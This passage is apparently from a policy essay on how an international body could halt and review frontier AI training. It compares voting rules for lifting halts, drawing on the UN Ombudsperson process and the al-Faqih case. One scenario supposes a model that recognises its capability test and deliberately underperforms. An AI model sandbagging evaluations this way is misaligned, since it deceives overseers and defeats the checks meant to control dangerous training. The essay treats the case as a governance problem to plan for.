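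Suppose an international body that halts AI training has 15 members, including two rivals, Country A and Country B. A company in Country A is training a large model. The treaty prohibits training any model that can complete at least seven of ten secret research projects without human help. Country B has an informant at the company who says an unfinished version of the model completed eight. Country B also has a stolen message about a new training method.

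Under the UN's listing rule, any member can block a proposal, so Country A would block the halt to protect its own company. A halt body would have to drop that rule. In this case, ten votes are enough to order a temporary halt, and eleven members vote for one. The developer petitions the reviewer the next day.

The reviewer reads the informant's report in a secure room at Country B's embassy and asks the developer for every checkpoint from the past three months. The developer learns that the concern is autonomous research, but not that it has an informant. The reviewer keeps the stolen message out of the report because other members might copy the method.

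**The model meets the threshold.** It completes eight projects in the new tests, and the developer's engineers find no fault with the procedure. The reviewer recommends keeping the halt. The case no longer depends on the informant's word, and the company, unlike the shopkeeper in Tunis, can examine the result that decided the case against it.

**The model falls short**, completing only three projects. The training records show that the answers to some projects had leaked into the earlier test, which explains the informant's honest mistake. The reviewer recommends lifting the halt but requiring another test before the developer greatly increases the computing power. A halt body would need conditions like this because the model will keep changing, whereas the Ombudsperson can recommend only that a name stay on the sanctions list or be removed.

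**The tests are inconclusive.** The model completes six projects, and there are signs that it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Under the Ombudsperson's approach, weak information would favour the petitioner. That is right for a man whose assets are frozen, but it could be reckless here. The reviewer could let the developer run the existing model under supervision and continue safety work, while keeping further training on hold for one more month. If the evidence were still inconclusive after that, the reviewer would decide on the balance of probabilities, so that doubt alone could not keep training on hold indefinitely.

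### Who could end a halt

Reverse consensus would be the most dangerous UN rule for a halt body to copy. If the reviewer recommended lifting the halt but other members pointed to a serious error in the tests, Country A could still end the halt by voting for its own company, even if the other 14 governments believed the run was dangerous.

Britain, where al-Faqih lived, could also have secured his removal from the 1267 list on its own, but in his case the rule protected an individual from a hostile majority. An AI developer backed by a powerful government would already be well protected, and the rule would protect it further.

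It would also give governments more reason to pressure the reviewer. Country A would need only one favourable recommendation, not the support of any other government, because its opponents could not overturn the recommendation without Country A's consent.

The following table compares rules for a recommendation to lift the halt, assuming that every eligible member votes:

| Rule | Votes needed to end the halt | Votes needed to keep it |
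|---|---|---|
| All 15 must agree to lift, as at the UN in 2009 | 15 | 1 |
| All 15 must agree to reject the recommendation (reverse consensus) | 1 | 15 |
| Reverse consensus without Countries A and B | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Two-thirds of the other 13 can reject it | 5 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| A majority of the other 13 can reject it | 7 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The 2009 rule has the opposite problem, because Country B could keep its rival halted for as long as it liked. Excluding both countries from a reverse-consensus vote stops them from deciding their own dispute, but one close ally of Country A could still decide it. A majority vote gives the reviewer's findings too little weight, since the members who ordered the halt could usually vote to keep it in place.

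The two-thirds rule looks like the best compromise. It would take nine uninvolved governments to stop a recommendation they thought dangerously wrong, so five could protect a sound one. The same rule should apply when the reviewer recommends keeping a halt, so that neither side has an advantage by default.

Al-Faqih's case shows the drawback of a two-thirds rule. Eleven of the 15 Committee members opposed his removal, so such a rule would have kept him on the list. A developer in a small country with few allies could suffer in the same way. Making the reviewer's decision final, as Emmerson wanted for the Ombudsperson, would avoid this problem. But governments refused to do so for individual terrorist suspects, and they would probably be more reluctant where their own security was at stake.

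None of these rules works with the two-member council that Scher and colleagues suggest as a starting point. If the United States accused a Chinese company, or China an American one, excluding both governments would leave nobody to vote. If both voted, the accuser could keep the halt in place under a consensus rule, and the company's government could end it under reverse consensus. The council would have to add members before it could settle such a dispute, or accept the reviewer's decision as final. Scher and colleagues allow for more members but want to limit how many governments must agree to change the rules, so that the coalition can respond quickly.

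A halt body should also leave out the UN provision that lets a single member send a disputed case to the Security Council. If Country B were a permanent member, it could send the recommendation there and veto it. Governments have never used this power to overturn an Ombudsperson's recommendation, but they would have much stronger reasons to use it against a rival's AI programme.

Country A might tell its developer to keep training even if the body votes for a halt. The other members could then restrict its supply of chips or impose sanctions, but both would take time to work. Country A's scientists should therefore take part in the tests from the beginning, because its government is more likely to enforce a halt if its own experts have seen the result.
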